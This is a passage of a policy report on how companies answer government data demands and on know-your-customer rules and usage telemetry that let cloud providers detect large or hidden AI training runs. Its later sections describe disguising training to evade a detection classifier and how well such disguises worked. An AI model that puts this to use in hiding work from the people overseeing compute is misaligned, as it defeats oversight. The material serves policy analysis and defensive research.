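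At that rate Yahoo would have owed $1.75 million after one week and about $1.8 billion after ten. If it had held out until the appeal court ruled, the total would have passed $28 billion. The judge threatened a fine but was less specific about the amount, according to a Wall Street Journal account that Talking Biz News quoted. The judge also refused to suspend the order during the appeal. Yahoo began complying that month and lost the appeal on August 22.

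The Justice Department later said it had only wanted to enforce a lawful court order, the NZ Herald reported. That is a reasonable defence of asking for a fine, since Yahoo had already had its hearing, but it is harder to defend a schedule of fines that could have bankrupted the company before its appeal was over.

The Protect America Act also protected companies that obeyed from lawsuits, so fear of liability does not explain Yahoo's refusal either. Tréguer suggests that Yahoo refused because of a scandal in China. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information about the dissident Shi Tao, who then received a ten-year prison sentence. At a congressional hearing in early November 2007, members called Yahoo's executives "moral pygmies". The US government took Yahoo to the secret court about two weeks later. This is only a hypothesis, but the timing fits, and Yahoo had recently promised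 to work with human rights groups on a code of conduct.

Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had agreed to scan its customers' incoming emails for US intelligence, and that a senior executive had resigned after finding out.

After Yahoo lost, the government got the court's permission to show other companies documents from the case to persuade them to cooperate, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. The public learned only in 2013 that Yahoo had fought the government, and the company released more than 1,500 pages of records the next year, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*.

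### Microsoft and the emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over account records kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Ireland. Its American staff could have retrieved them remotely.

Microsoft argued that the search would take place in Dublin and that Congress had never authorised American judges to order searches abroad. Courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The government answered that the search was not foreign, because Microsoft would disclose the emails in the United States. Microsoft lost in the trial court in 2014 and accepted a finding of contempt so that it could appeal. The appeals court ruled for Microsoft in July 2016, and the Supreme Court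 agreed to hear the case.

In March 2018, before the Supreme Court ruled, Congress settled the matter with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to hand over data in their possession, custody or control wherever they store it. A provider can ask a judge to cancel or change a demand if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and if complying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. The government got a new warrant under the Act, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in April.

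Microsoft had supported the bill, along with Apple, Google and Facebook. Microsoft gave up the principle it had defended for more than four years, in exchange for clearer rules and a procedure for handling conflicting laws.

*Cooperation or Resistance?* points to differences in network design to explain why Microsoft brought this case, rather than Google or Facebook, which also had customers around the world. Microsoft tried to store each customer's data in a nearby data centre, so it could easily tell which emails were abroad. It was asking the courts for a rule based on location, which would have been harder for Google and Facebook to follow because they moved data around the world.

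Microsoft also depended on business from several governments and had to reassure those that did not want American prosecutors reading their email. European public bodies pay the company around €2 billion a year, according to Tréguer.

### Apple and the locked iPhone

In February 2016 a judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the two San Bernardino attackers, who had killed 14 people the previous December. The phone limited how quickly anyone could guess its passcode and might erase its contents after ten wrong guesses. The order required Apple to write software to remove those protections so the FBI could try every possible code.

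The judge relied on the All Writs Act, as the Supreme Court had in the New York Telephone case. Apple replied that making a company write a tool to defeat its own security went far beyond borrowing a few telephone lines, as in that case, and that the tool would endanger other customers. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, explained the refusal in an open letter. In late March the FBI got into the phone with an outside party's help and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the question. In a separate drug case in New York, another judge had already rejected the government's use of the Act against Apple.

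*Cooperation or Resistance?* notes that Apple had complied with such orders at least seventy times before, and attributes its later resistance to its business model. Apple mainly sells devices, while many of its competitors make money by analysing what their users do. Fighting publicly over encryption let Apple advertise that difference.

Since 2014 Apple had designed its phones so that it could not simply extract the data from a locked one. That explains part of its resistance, but Apple also refused to unlock the phone in the New York case, which ran an older operating system that it knew how to get past. It had given the FBI the San Bernardino phone's online backups, which it could read. Customers who backed up their phones to Apple's servers had much stronger protection for the data on the phone than for the copy on the servers.

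### What companies do on an ordinary day

These cases are famous partly because they are rare. In the first half of 2017, Facebook received 32,716 requests from US law enforcement and produced at least some data for 85 percent of them. Google did so for 81 percent of 16,823 requests and Twitter for 77 percent of 2,111. A request may produce no data because the company has no matching account or sends back a request that contains a mistake, so the remainder were not all principled refusals. When companies did produce data, they did not necessarily give the police everything they asked for.

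By 2022, Google and Meta were together receiving more than 230,000 US government demands a year. *Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries* (2024) draws on 47 interviews with company staff who answer search warrants and with the investigators and prosecutors who write them. The staff mostly wanted to process the warrants quickly and cared less about helping or obstructing the government.

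Companies often had trouble working out which data a warrant covered. Investigators might describe the data in outdated or incorrect terms, and the companies did not know enough about the case to tell what the investigators meant. Staff therefore set their own limits, such as a range of dates or a maximum number of accounts, and sometimes handed over data that the warrant did not cover or left out data that it did. The judge who approved the warrant was unlikely to notice, so compliance departments sometimes decided how much the government could search.

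### Comparing the incentives

The table sets the three internet companies beside AT&T, which helped the NSA after September 2001, and Qwest, which refused.

| | AT&T | Qwest | Yahoo | Microsoft | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government contracts | Large | Wanted more | Small | Large | Small |
| Foreign customers | Few | Few | Many | Many | Many |
| Safe from US lawsuits if it complied? | Uncertain until 2008 | Uncertain until 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
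| Dispute public at the time? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Able to comply? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In California, only by writing new software |
| Outcome | Complied | Refused, and the NSA did not sue | Lost and complied | Won, then Congress changed the law | FBI got in another way |

AT&T and Qwest were similar on these measures, but AT&T complied and Qwest refused. Much therefore depends on the executives and lawyers in charge, not only on incentives. Of these measures, having many foreign customers best matches the pattern of resistance, since all three companies that had them went to court. But those three are also West Coast technology companies with a similar culture, and five well-known cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

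Government contracts give officials something to bargain with. In 1992 the head of the FBI asked AT&T to drop its telephone encryption in favour of a system that the NSA had helped develop, later known as the Clipper chip. AT&T was then renegotiating a federal contract worth more than $10 billion, according to Tréguer. But Microsoft sued the US government despite selling it a great deal. It may have felt safer because federal agencies could not easily replace its software.

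Legal immunity does not guarantee cooperation either, since Yahoo fought even though it already had protection.

Secrecy left Yahoo without allies, though it didn't stop the company from starting its case. A secrecy order can also keep customers from learning about demands they might object to. In 2023 Apple said the US government had prohibited it from disclosing demands for data about push notifications, the alerts that apps send to a phone through Apple's or Google's servers. Schneier's *Spying through Push Notifications* reported that Apple told the public only after Senator Ron Wyden had raised the matter.

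A company can protect customers through product design even when the law favours the government, because a judge cannot make it produce a key that it doesn't have. It has to design the product that way before the order arrives, though, and the San Bernardino order tested whether a court could make a company undo that design afterwards.

### Can a self-interested company be a check?

Critics of this arrangement point out that resistance is selective. In January 2006 Google refused to give the Justice Department search records covering millions of users, while Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL complied with similar subpoenas. A court later ordered Google to hand over some of the requested data. Google was days away from launching a censored search engine in China, and many commentators suspected that it refused in order to get good publicity about privacy. Whatever its motive, the refusal benefited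 only people who used Google.

Tréguer calls this behaviour "double-dealing", meaning that a company claims to act on principle while strengthening its own market position. He finds that American internet companies resisted publicly between 2013 and 2015, then cooperated more as public attention shifted from surveillance to terrorism. The legal scholar Avidan Cover argues that providers cannot check the government at all, because cooperating with it serves their own interests.

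A second complaint is that nobody elected these companies. Cory Doctorow (2023) writes that Americans have the "imperial fiat of giant tech companies" where they ought to have privacy laws. Rozenshtein partly agrees, and warns against relying on companies to repair failures of democracy, since their views may be idiosyncratic and the market only loosely rewards them for doing what the public wants. He is particularly worried about encryption that defeats a valid warrant, because it lets a company overrule a decision that legislators and judges were entitled to make.

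Samuel (2018), in *The New Writs of Assistance*, doubts that companies can refuse government demands for long. Congress has given the government broad powers to demand information, and courts have often read the All Writs Act generously. The Yahoo and Microsoft cases support this view, since Yahoo lost in court and Microsoft's win lasted only until Congress acted. Instead of relying on companies to refuse, Samuel would limit how much they can learn about people and how long they can keep that information.

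A company with selfish motives can still make the government obey the law. Customers can hardly sue over requests for their data because they rarely know about them. The company knows about the requests, has lawyers, and sees enough requests to notice when officials use a practice routinely. In 2016 Microsoft sued over secrecy orders after receiving nearly 2,600 in 18 months, more than two-thirds of them with no end date. In October 2017 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to justify each order individually and generally limit it to a year, and Microsoft dropped the suit. Microsoft wanted to reassure its business customers, but the new policy applied to every provider's customers.

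James Madison defended the separation of powers in 1788 by arguing that the ambition of one branch would restrain another. A similar argument treats a company's self-interest as a check on government. This is convincing when the company goes to court, because a judge then decides whether it is right. The argument is weaker when the company settles the matter itself through product design, and it fails when the company benefits from cooperating quietly, because then nobody sues and the public may not find out for years.

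### What to expect from an intermediary

An intermediary will usually obey a routine demand with valid paperwork, because refusing would be expensive and would probably fail. It is more likely to fight when a demand is new, the law is unclear and complying would damage something it sells. Foreign customers and a public dispute also make resistance more likely, though neither guarantees it. A government can make compliance more likely by classifying the request, offering immunity or reminding the company of a contract.

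Even a determined company mostly just delays government demands. Yahoo held out for nearly six months after the government took it to court, Microsoft for more than four years and Apple for about six weeks. That can be long enough for a judge or legislature to step in, but either may side with the government.

Providers are also likely to protect some customers more than others. For 13 years, Google scanned Gmail messages to target advertising, despite complaints from individual users and privacy groups. It announced in 2017 that it would stop. According to *Cooperation or Resistance?*, this was apparently because corporate customers were uneasy. If companies treat government demands the same way, a provider will fight hardest for the customers that bring in the most money. An AI developer with a contract worth billions could expect more help from its provider's lawyers than a university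 laboratory renting a few dozen chips.

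## What do know-your-customer proposals ask cloud providers to do?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a company to check who its customers are, watch for suspicious behaviour and report it without being asked. Telephone and internet companies, by contrast, usually learned that the government was interested in a customer when officials made a request. Banks have worked under KYC rules for decades. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending them to companies that rent out AI chips, an idea that Microsoft had also backed.

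### How the scheme works

The scheme would cover providers with enough chips to train a frontier model, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Egan and Heim leave open whether it should also cover technology companies that use their chips only for their own work.

A provider would have to check only customers whose usage passes a threshold, measured in total arithmetic operations. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate this total from the hours and the speed of the chips without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggest starting at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models in 2023. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so any customer that reached the threshold could afford the paperwork. The government would review the threshold regularly as training methods and risks changed.

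Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would collect its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and the names of its directors. It would also identify the beneficial owners (the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it) and record their nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. It would check this information against government registries. The customer would explain in general terms what it wanted the chips for, and the provider might look into anyone the customer was subletting them to.

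The government would give providers a list of warning signs. Some concern identity, such as an owner on a US sanctions list or directors with strong ties to a "country of concern". Others concern behaviour, such as funding from an unclear source or a request for far more compute than the leading models need. The provider would have to report any customer that matched the profile, and keep records of large amounts of compute it had supplied or refused to supply.

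Providers would cut off customers who reached the threshold without completing the checks. They would also need a licence to supply that much compute to anyone on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations it considers a security risk. If a customer broke the rules, the government could order the provider to pause or end its service. Providers that deliberately ignored their duties would face fines, and employees who exposed them might earn a reward.

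### One customer from sign-up to report

Suppose a start-up called Alder wants to rent 20,000 chips for six months. Each can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40 percent of that speed. Together they would perform about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day. Suppose also that the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) supported this figure as a starting point. Alder would reach the threshold after about 145 days. The provider can see this from the contract, so it starts the checks before Alder gets access.

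Alder gives the provider its incorporation papers and says it will run a chatbot for the public. A holding company owns 40 percent of Alder, so the provider asks who owns that company. Alder names an investor. The investor is not on any sanctions list, so the provider opens the account.

Heim and Egan suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which Alder reaches on about days 72 and 116. By the second warning, the provider has noticed that very little data leaves Alder's chips. A popular chatbot would constantly send answers to its users, so this looks more like training. Alder says it has decided to train its own model and asks for 20,000 more chips. The provider asks where the money is coming from, and neither Alder nor the investor gives a clear answer.

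Unclear funding is on the list of warning signs, so the provider reports Alder to the Commerce Department. It sends the names of Alder's directors and owners, the number of chips and hours, the purpose Alder first gave and the reasons for its suspicion. Officials can then investigate, order a pause or do nothing.

Alder may be innocent, since start-ups often change their plans and investors may want privacy. The report does not cover what the model can do, because the provider has not examined it. A more careful company could have said from the start that it was training a model and arranged a plausible investor. It might then have finished a dangerous model without matching any of the warning signs.

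### Why not just restrict chip sales?

When Egan and Heim were writing, the United States already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud, which some members of Congress also wanted to ban. Egan and Heim argued against a complete ban because it would push Chinese developers towards suppliers that the US government could not observe.

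Heim and Egan also thought renting out chips was less risky than selling them. A company can buy chips a few at a time and combine them into a large cluster, but a provider keeps control of the chips it rents out and can see how much each customer uses. The government could therefore permit small projects, stop large ones and change the limits quickly. Heim and Egan proposed that providers report every six months how much compute customers in each region were renting, to catch suspicious growth below the threshold.

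However, if Alder downloads its finished model before the order to cut it off arrives, it can still run the model elsewhere on far fewer chips than training required.

### Four jobs for a provider

Heim and colleagues later made this scheme part of a broader plan that gives providers four jobs. One is securing AI systems, for example by using guards, locks and firewalls to stop thieves from copying a trained model. Another is keeping records so that investigators can trace who trained an AI system that has caused harm.

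The third job is verifying customers' claims. A developer might claim that it used its chips to train several models too small to require a report, rather than one large model that required one. The provider would check that claim against the usage data. The fourth job is enforcement, such as withholding chips until a developer proves that it has notified the government of a large training run.

Heim and colleagues present this as a model for debate and say parts of it are not ready to become policy. Providers' ordinary security can probably stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers working for a state. Providers can estimate how much computing a customer used but cannot confirm which data went into a model without seeing the customer's code or data. The plan works less well when the provider and the developer are the same company, because that company gains from hiding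 a violation. Strict rules could also keep smaller companies out of the market or send customers to countries with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues add that a government with the power to halt training would need an appeals process.

### What happened when banks had to know their customers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules have a mixed record in finance, though *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls cloud KYC "a natural extension of its success in finance". US banks must verify their customers' identities, look more closely at risky ones, and report both suspicious activity and cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. These reports go to FinCEN, a unit of the Treasury. Its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, or about 13,000 a day, and 21.5 million cash reports. About 335,000 banks and other businesses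 file them.

Investigators do use the reports. Of the investigations that the tax service's criminal branch opened in 2025, 88.6 percent had at least one report linked to the main suspect, but only 11.7 percent began with a report. In many of the others, investigators may have found the reports after they already had a suspect, which is useful but much less impressive than detecting a new crime.

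The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that police and other agencies had used FinCEN's main search portal to open only about 5.4 percent of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The figure does not cover suspicious activity reports, which contain more information and may be read more often. In 2022 the ABA Banking Journal quoted GAO's finding that agencies largely do not record how they use bank reports, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones helped.

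The checks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, nearly 180 times the $229 million budget proposed for FinCEN in 2024. The estimate covers more than identity checks and comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services. Compliance costs smaller banks more relative to their size, according to Reg Report's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020).

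It is much harder to say how much criminal money the system stops. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze well under 1 percent of the criminal money passing through the world's financial system, probably about 0.2 percent. The estimate is old and rough, and leaves out criminals the checks deterred. FinCEN gets better results when victims report their losses quickly. In 2025 its programme for recovering stolen funds received reports of $362.6 million in losses, and its partners froze half the money.

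Banks also have a reason to report too much, because missing a suspicious payment can bring a large penalty, while filing an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. In 1985 regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 after more than a decade of weak enforcement, and reporting by banks rose sharply. FinCEN's fines in 2025 came to more than $1.3 billion.

FinCEN has told banks to file reports on cannabis businesses even where state law permits their work. In about 80 percent of these reports, the bank noted only that its customer sold cannabis and raised no suspicion, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). In another 13 percent, the bank recorded that it had ended the relationship. Because banks filed these reports on FinCEN's instructions, the reports are better evidence of a badly designed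 rule than of nervous banks. They also do not show how many of the dropped customers had done anything wrong.

### Which lessons apply to cloud companies?

Few companies rent enough compute to train a frontier model. Heim and Egan estimated that fewer than a dozen were training at the scale of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2023, though they expected the number to grow. With so few customers, a regulator could read every report in full. The cost of background checks would also matter less. Heim and Egan calculated that a training run of that size would cost at least $350 million in the cloud, so even a thorough check costing $1 million would add less than 0.3 percent.

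But having few customers makes each one more valuable. A large bank loses little income by closing a cannabis shop's account, whereas Lambda would lose a great deal by dropping Anthropic, which has agreed to pay it $35 billion over six years. A cloud provider is therefore more likely to report too little than too much about its largest customers. It might still turn away a small foreign laboratory, as banks turn away cannabis shops, because checking it costs more than its business is worth.

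Thresholds also go out of date. The US Treasury set the $10,000 limit for cash reports in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation. With adjustment, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculated that an adjusted limit would have cut the number of reports each year since 2014 by at least 90 percent. A compute threshold is harder to maintain because it may need to move in either direction. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because they bring more ordinary customers above it, while better training methods are a reason to lower it.

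Bank customers learned to avoid reports by splitting large deposits into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could similarly split a training run between providers. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult, because each new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold sits just above today's largest models, a developer training a next-generation model would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one. But a developer that wanted to exceed the threshold by only 50 percent would need just two.

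Providers could catch some of this by comparing customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method that reveals only the customers two providers have in common, but the providers would need assurance that sharing this information would not break antitrust law.

Shell companies are a harder problem. Egan and Heim expected help from a federal rule that would require companies to disclose their owners to FinCEN from January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies created in the United States, so providers now have less information against which to check an American start-up's answers. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) still describes the misuse of corporate structures as a significant risk to the US financial system.

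### Objections and replies

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of all foreign customers and file extra reports on large AI training runs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) replied that know-your-customer rules were costly, especially for small businesses, and did little to reduce abuse on a large scale. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the rules would also make American cloud companies less competitive.

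These objections are strong against checking everyone who rents a server, but weaker against checking a few companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Heim and Egan make this point when they compare their scheme with banking, where the rules affect every customer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, took a middle position and recommended that the department go ahead only with the identity checks for now. Even Microsoft asked for less data collection than the department wanted (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

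Another objection is that providers lack the information the government wants. A joint industry letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, said that providers could not readily see how customers trained their models or protected them from hackers. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected providers to rely on customers to disclose this information. The i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, wanted the rules to let providers accept customers' own certifications about their models (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024). That would save providers work, but a provider that only forwards a developer's statements is not checking them.

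Egan and Heim's scheme avoids part of this problem because it uses identity documents and billing data, which providers can mostly obtain already. In their later comment, they argue for a common rule even if providers already investigate such large customers, because without one some companies will do only what the law strictly requires and the government will not receive consistent reports.

The civil-liberties objection is about who gets customers' information. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but opposed the requirement to report subscriber information. The industry letter asked how the rule would fit with the Stored Communications Act, which stops providers from disclosing customer records without legal process. ITIF warned that collecting and sharing more customer information would create privacy risks.

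Heim and colleagues reply that their plan mostly concerns a few large companies, and that privacy law protects companies less than individuals. That limits the number of people affected, but the scheme would still collect directors' and owners' personal details. A company can also have good reasons to keep its plans from the government, for instance if it is suing an agency or competing with a government contractor. Covering only a few companies doesn't resolve this concern, because it makes each one easier to single out.

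Allison and Triolo report that French AI experts feared for their companies' trade secrets and thought the American rules could slow other countries' progress. Allison and Triolo propose that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information under an agreement. American cloud companies would confirm that a developer had notified its government but would not routinely send details of foreign training runs to the US government. This would protect a French developer's secrets from the US government but not from the French government.

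## What can a provider see of a customer's work without reading its code?

A provider can count the chips a customer rents, measure how heavily the customer uses them and often tell whether the customer is training a model or running one. The cloud industry objects that providers cannot readily see how customers train their models, which is largely true of the details.

### What providers already hold

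Providers gather most of this information to send bills, keep their machines working and catch fraud. Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and conducted six interviews with providers to find out what they collect. The table summarises the results for a customer that rents a cluster, a group of machines linked so they can work on one task.

| Kind of data | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
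|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Often |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
| Contents | Code, training data, settings | Normally no | Not applicable |

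Billing data is the hardest to fake, because even a customer that invents a company name can't use 10,000 chips while paying for 1,000. Providers promise not to look at a customer's data without permission, unless they must do so to keep the machines running or to comply with a legal order.

### Counting the operations

Heim and colleagues use the term compute accounting for estimating how much arithmetic a customer's chips have done. The simplest version needs only the bill and an assumption about how efficiently the customer works:

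operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform each second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice.

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and the chips run at 40 percent of that speed on average. Together they perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations over the 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). That total is above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in the EU's AI Act and below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold that a US executive order used until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

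The provider may not know the real utilisation. The total would be 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> at 25 percent and 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> at 60 percent. Even at 100 percent it would be only 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the provider can apparently rule out a run of 10<sup>26</sup> from the bill alone.

But peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have already trained large models in such low-precision formats. If the figure of 10<sup>15</sup> assumed 16-bit numbers and the customer used 8-bit ones, the ceiling would be about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the provider could no longer rule out a run above the higher mark.

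Measurements from the machines can narrow the range. Counters in each chip record how many instructions it has carried out, and a provider can also measure how fast data moves in and out of the chip's memory. Power use is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

Even a good estimate covers everything the customer did with the chips. A total of 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could come from training one large model, training ten smaller ones, or answering users' questions for three months. To tell these apart, the provider needs to know what kind of work the chips were doing.

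### Training a model or running one?

Workload classification means working out the kind of job from usage data. It is possible because training a model puts different demands on the machines than running it does.

A model processes text in small pieces called tokens. Running a finished model, known as inference, takes one pass of calculations per token. Training adds a second, backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model's internal numbers, or weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the first, so training needs roughly three times as much computing per token as inference.

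The chips in a large training run also have to keep exchanging results. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes training as tightly coupled and hard to move, whereas copies of a finished model can run in many places close to its users. A provider would therefore expect a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little to the internet.

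Earlier experiments suggested that a computer could learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment that used records of more than 3,000 jobs to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The researchers also ran most of the jobs themselves, using more uniform software than real customers do, and nobody was trying to hide anything.

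In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether training can be detected when somebody is trying to hide it. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip: 867 training runs, 352 runs of finished models and 185 other jobs, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second they recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and the flow of data in and out. Collecting these readings does not noticeably slow the job or reveal the code.

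They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to decide whether each half-minute of readings came from AI training. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, identifying 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagging about 3 percent of the other work. On undisguised jobs, it was also at least 99 percent accurate with a chip model that was not in its training data.

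Nearly half of the training runs were disguised as something else. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. In the first round, a classifier trained only on undisguised jobs detected between 6 and 96 percent of the disguised training, depending on the method. By the end, the classifier detected at least 90 percent of the training in 15 of the 20 families of disguise, even though the researchers left each family out of the training data when testing on it.

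The disguises worked best when the evader could study the classifier. Some then escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. Retraining improved the classifier, but it still caught only 43 to 87 percent of new disguises of this kind. A provider that used such a system would need to keep the system's details secret and update it often.

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage, because a customer cannot train a model without using energy on the backward pass. But energy use alone doesn't show that a customer is training, because the provider doesn't know how many tokens the customer processed, and running a model on three times as many tokens would use about as much energy as training it. The classifier therefore also has to rely on patterns over time, such as how power and memory use change together. Customers can alter these patterns more easily, but doing so usually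 slows training, which can cost a great deal at frontier scale.

The experiment was also tiny by industry standards. No job used more than eight chips, and together the jobs used about 117 chip-hours, as much as a 10,000-chip cluster uses in 42 seconds. Disguises that spread work across several chips were the easiest to detect, at 99.6 percent or better, because the traffic between the chips gave further clues. That is encouraging for larger clusters, but nobody has shown that the result holds for tens of thousands of chips.

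False alarms matter more in a real cloud, where undeclared training would be rare. If 1,000 customers are doing other work and ten are secretly training, a 3 percent error rate produces about 30 false alarms. A provider could reduce false alarms by watching each job for days instead of half a minute, though a job mistaken for training at first may still look like training days later. Heim and colleagues also recommend investigating cases where the classifier is unsure.

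The readings must also be genuine. A customer that rents only part of a machine cannot easily tamper with them, because the provider controls the underlying software. A company that runs its own data centre can, so Rahman and Tajdari would require tamper-resistant chips there. A customer that rents whole machines and controls all their software could also tamper with the readings. Rahman and Tajdari describe related work by Monfared and colleagues (2026), who looked for signals in timing and memory that remain useful when the machine's owner cannot be trusted. Another 2026 system, WAVE, identified different kinds of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but its detailed measurements made jobs take at least 13 times as long.

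Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts a task many times and the developer trains it to repeat what worked. Much of the computing therefore goes into running the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules as the two kinds of work become more alike.

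### What stays hidden

Even a perfect classifier would reveal only the type of work. Two customers might each rent 10,000 chips for 90 days, one to train a model that designs medicines and the other to train a model that designs toxins. Their bills, power use and network traffic could look the same, because the difference is in the training data, which the provider cannot see.

The provider also could not tell whether a customer had tested its model for dangerous abilities. In a safety test, the customer gives the model questions or tasks and grades what it does, which looks like any other inference. Testing may also use only a small fraction of the customer's chips, so the provider would not notice if the customer skipped it.

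The same goes for agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own by using software tools. The chips do the arithmetic that produces each word or command, so an agent repairing a program and one breaking into somebody's server may load the chips in much the same way.

### Confidential computing

Some customers want to be sure that the provider cannot read their work even if it tries. Confidential computing offers this through a protected area inside the processor, called a trusted execution environment. Nvidia's H100 has one, as do many data-centre processors from AMD and Intel. In outline, it works like this:

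1. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software that is about to run.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that only a genuine chip has.
3. The customer checks the signature and the fingerprint, and only then sends the key that unlocks its code and data.
4. The processor keeps the protected memory encrypted or closed off, so the provider's staff and software cannot read it.

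The provider still knows how many chips the customer rents, for how long and roughly how much power they use, so it can still measure the customer's compute use. Classifying the work may become harder if the protection also hides readings from inside the chip. The provider can no longer inspect the code when it suspects something or when a court orders it to, much as Apple could not simply extract the data from a locked phone. This helps the provider shield customers but makes it harder to investigate them.

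The same technology could let a customer prove one fact about its work without revealing the rest. For example, a regulator may want to know whether a developer ran a particular safety test. The regulator and developer agree on a test program and record its fingerprint. The protected area runs the program on the model, then signs a statement containing the score and the fingerprints of the program and the model. The regulator can check the statement without seeing the model.

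In 2024 Heim and colleagues found that nobody had yet fully validated these methods in commercial use. One proposal for proving which data went into a model still required the developer to show sensitive data to the verifier. A signed statement also doesn't cover models the developer chose to leave out. The provider's records could help reveal such omissions. If the signed statements account for only 60 percent of the chip-hours on the bill, the developer has to explain the other 40 percent.

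### Do training thresholds still work?

Compute accounting is useful to a regulator only if the amount of computing indicates the danger, and that link has weakened. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

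A rule that applied to training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would therefore have missed most of the year's new models from Anthropic, a leading developer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

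This is less of a problem for rules that count all of a customer's computing, as Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme does. At 40 percent utilisation, a site with 100,000 chips like those in the earlier example could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days, so the scheme would soon require a check on any customer that rented the whole site, however it divided the work. Developers also run many experiments before they train a model for release, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

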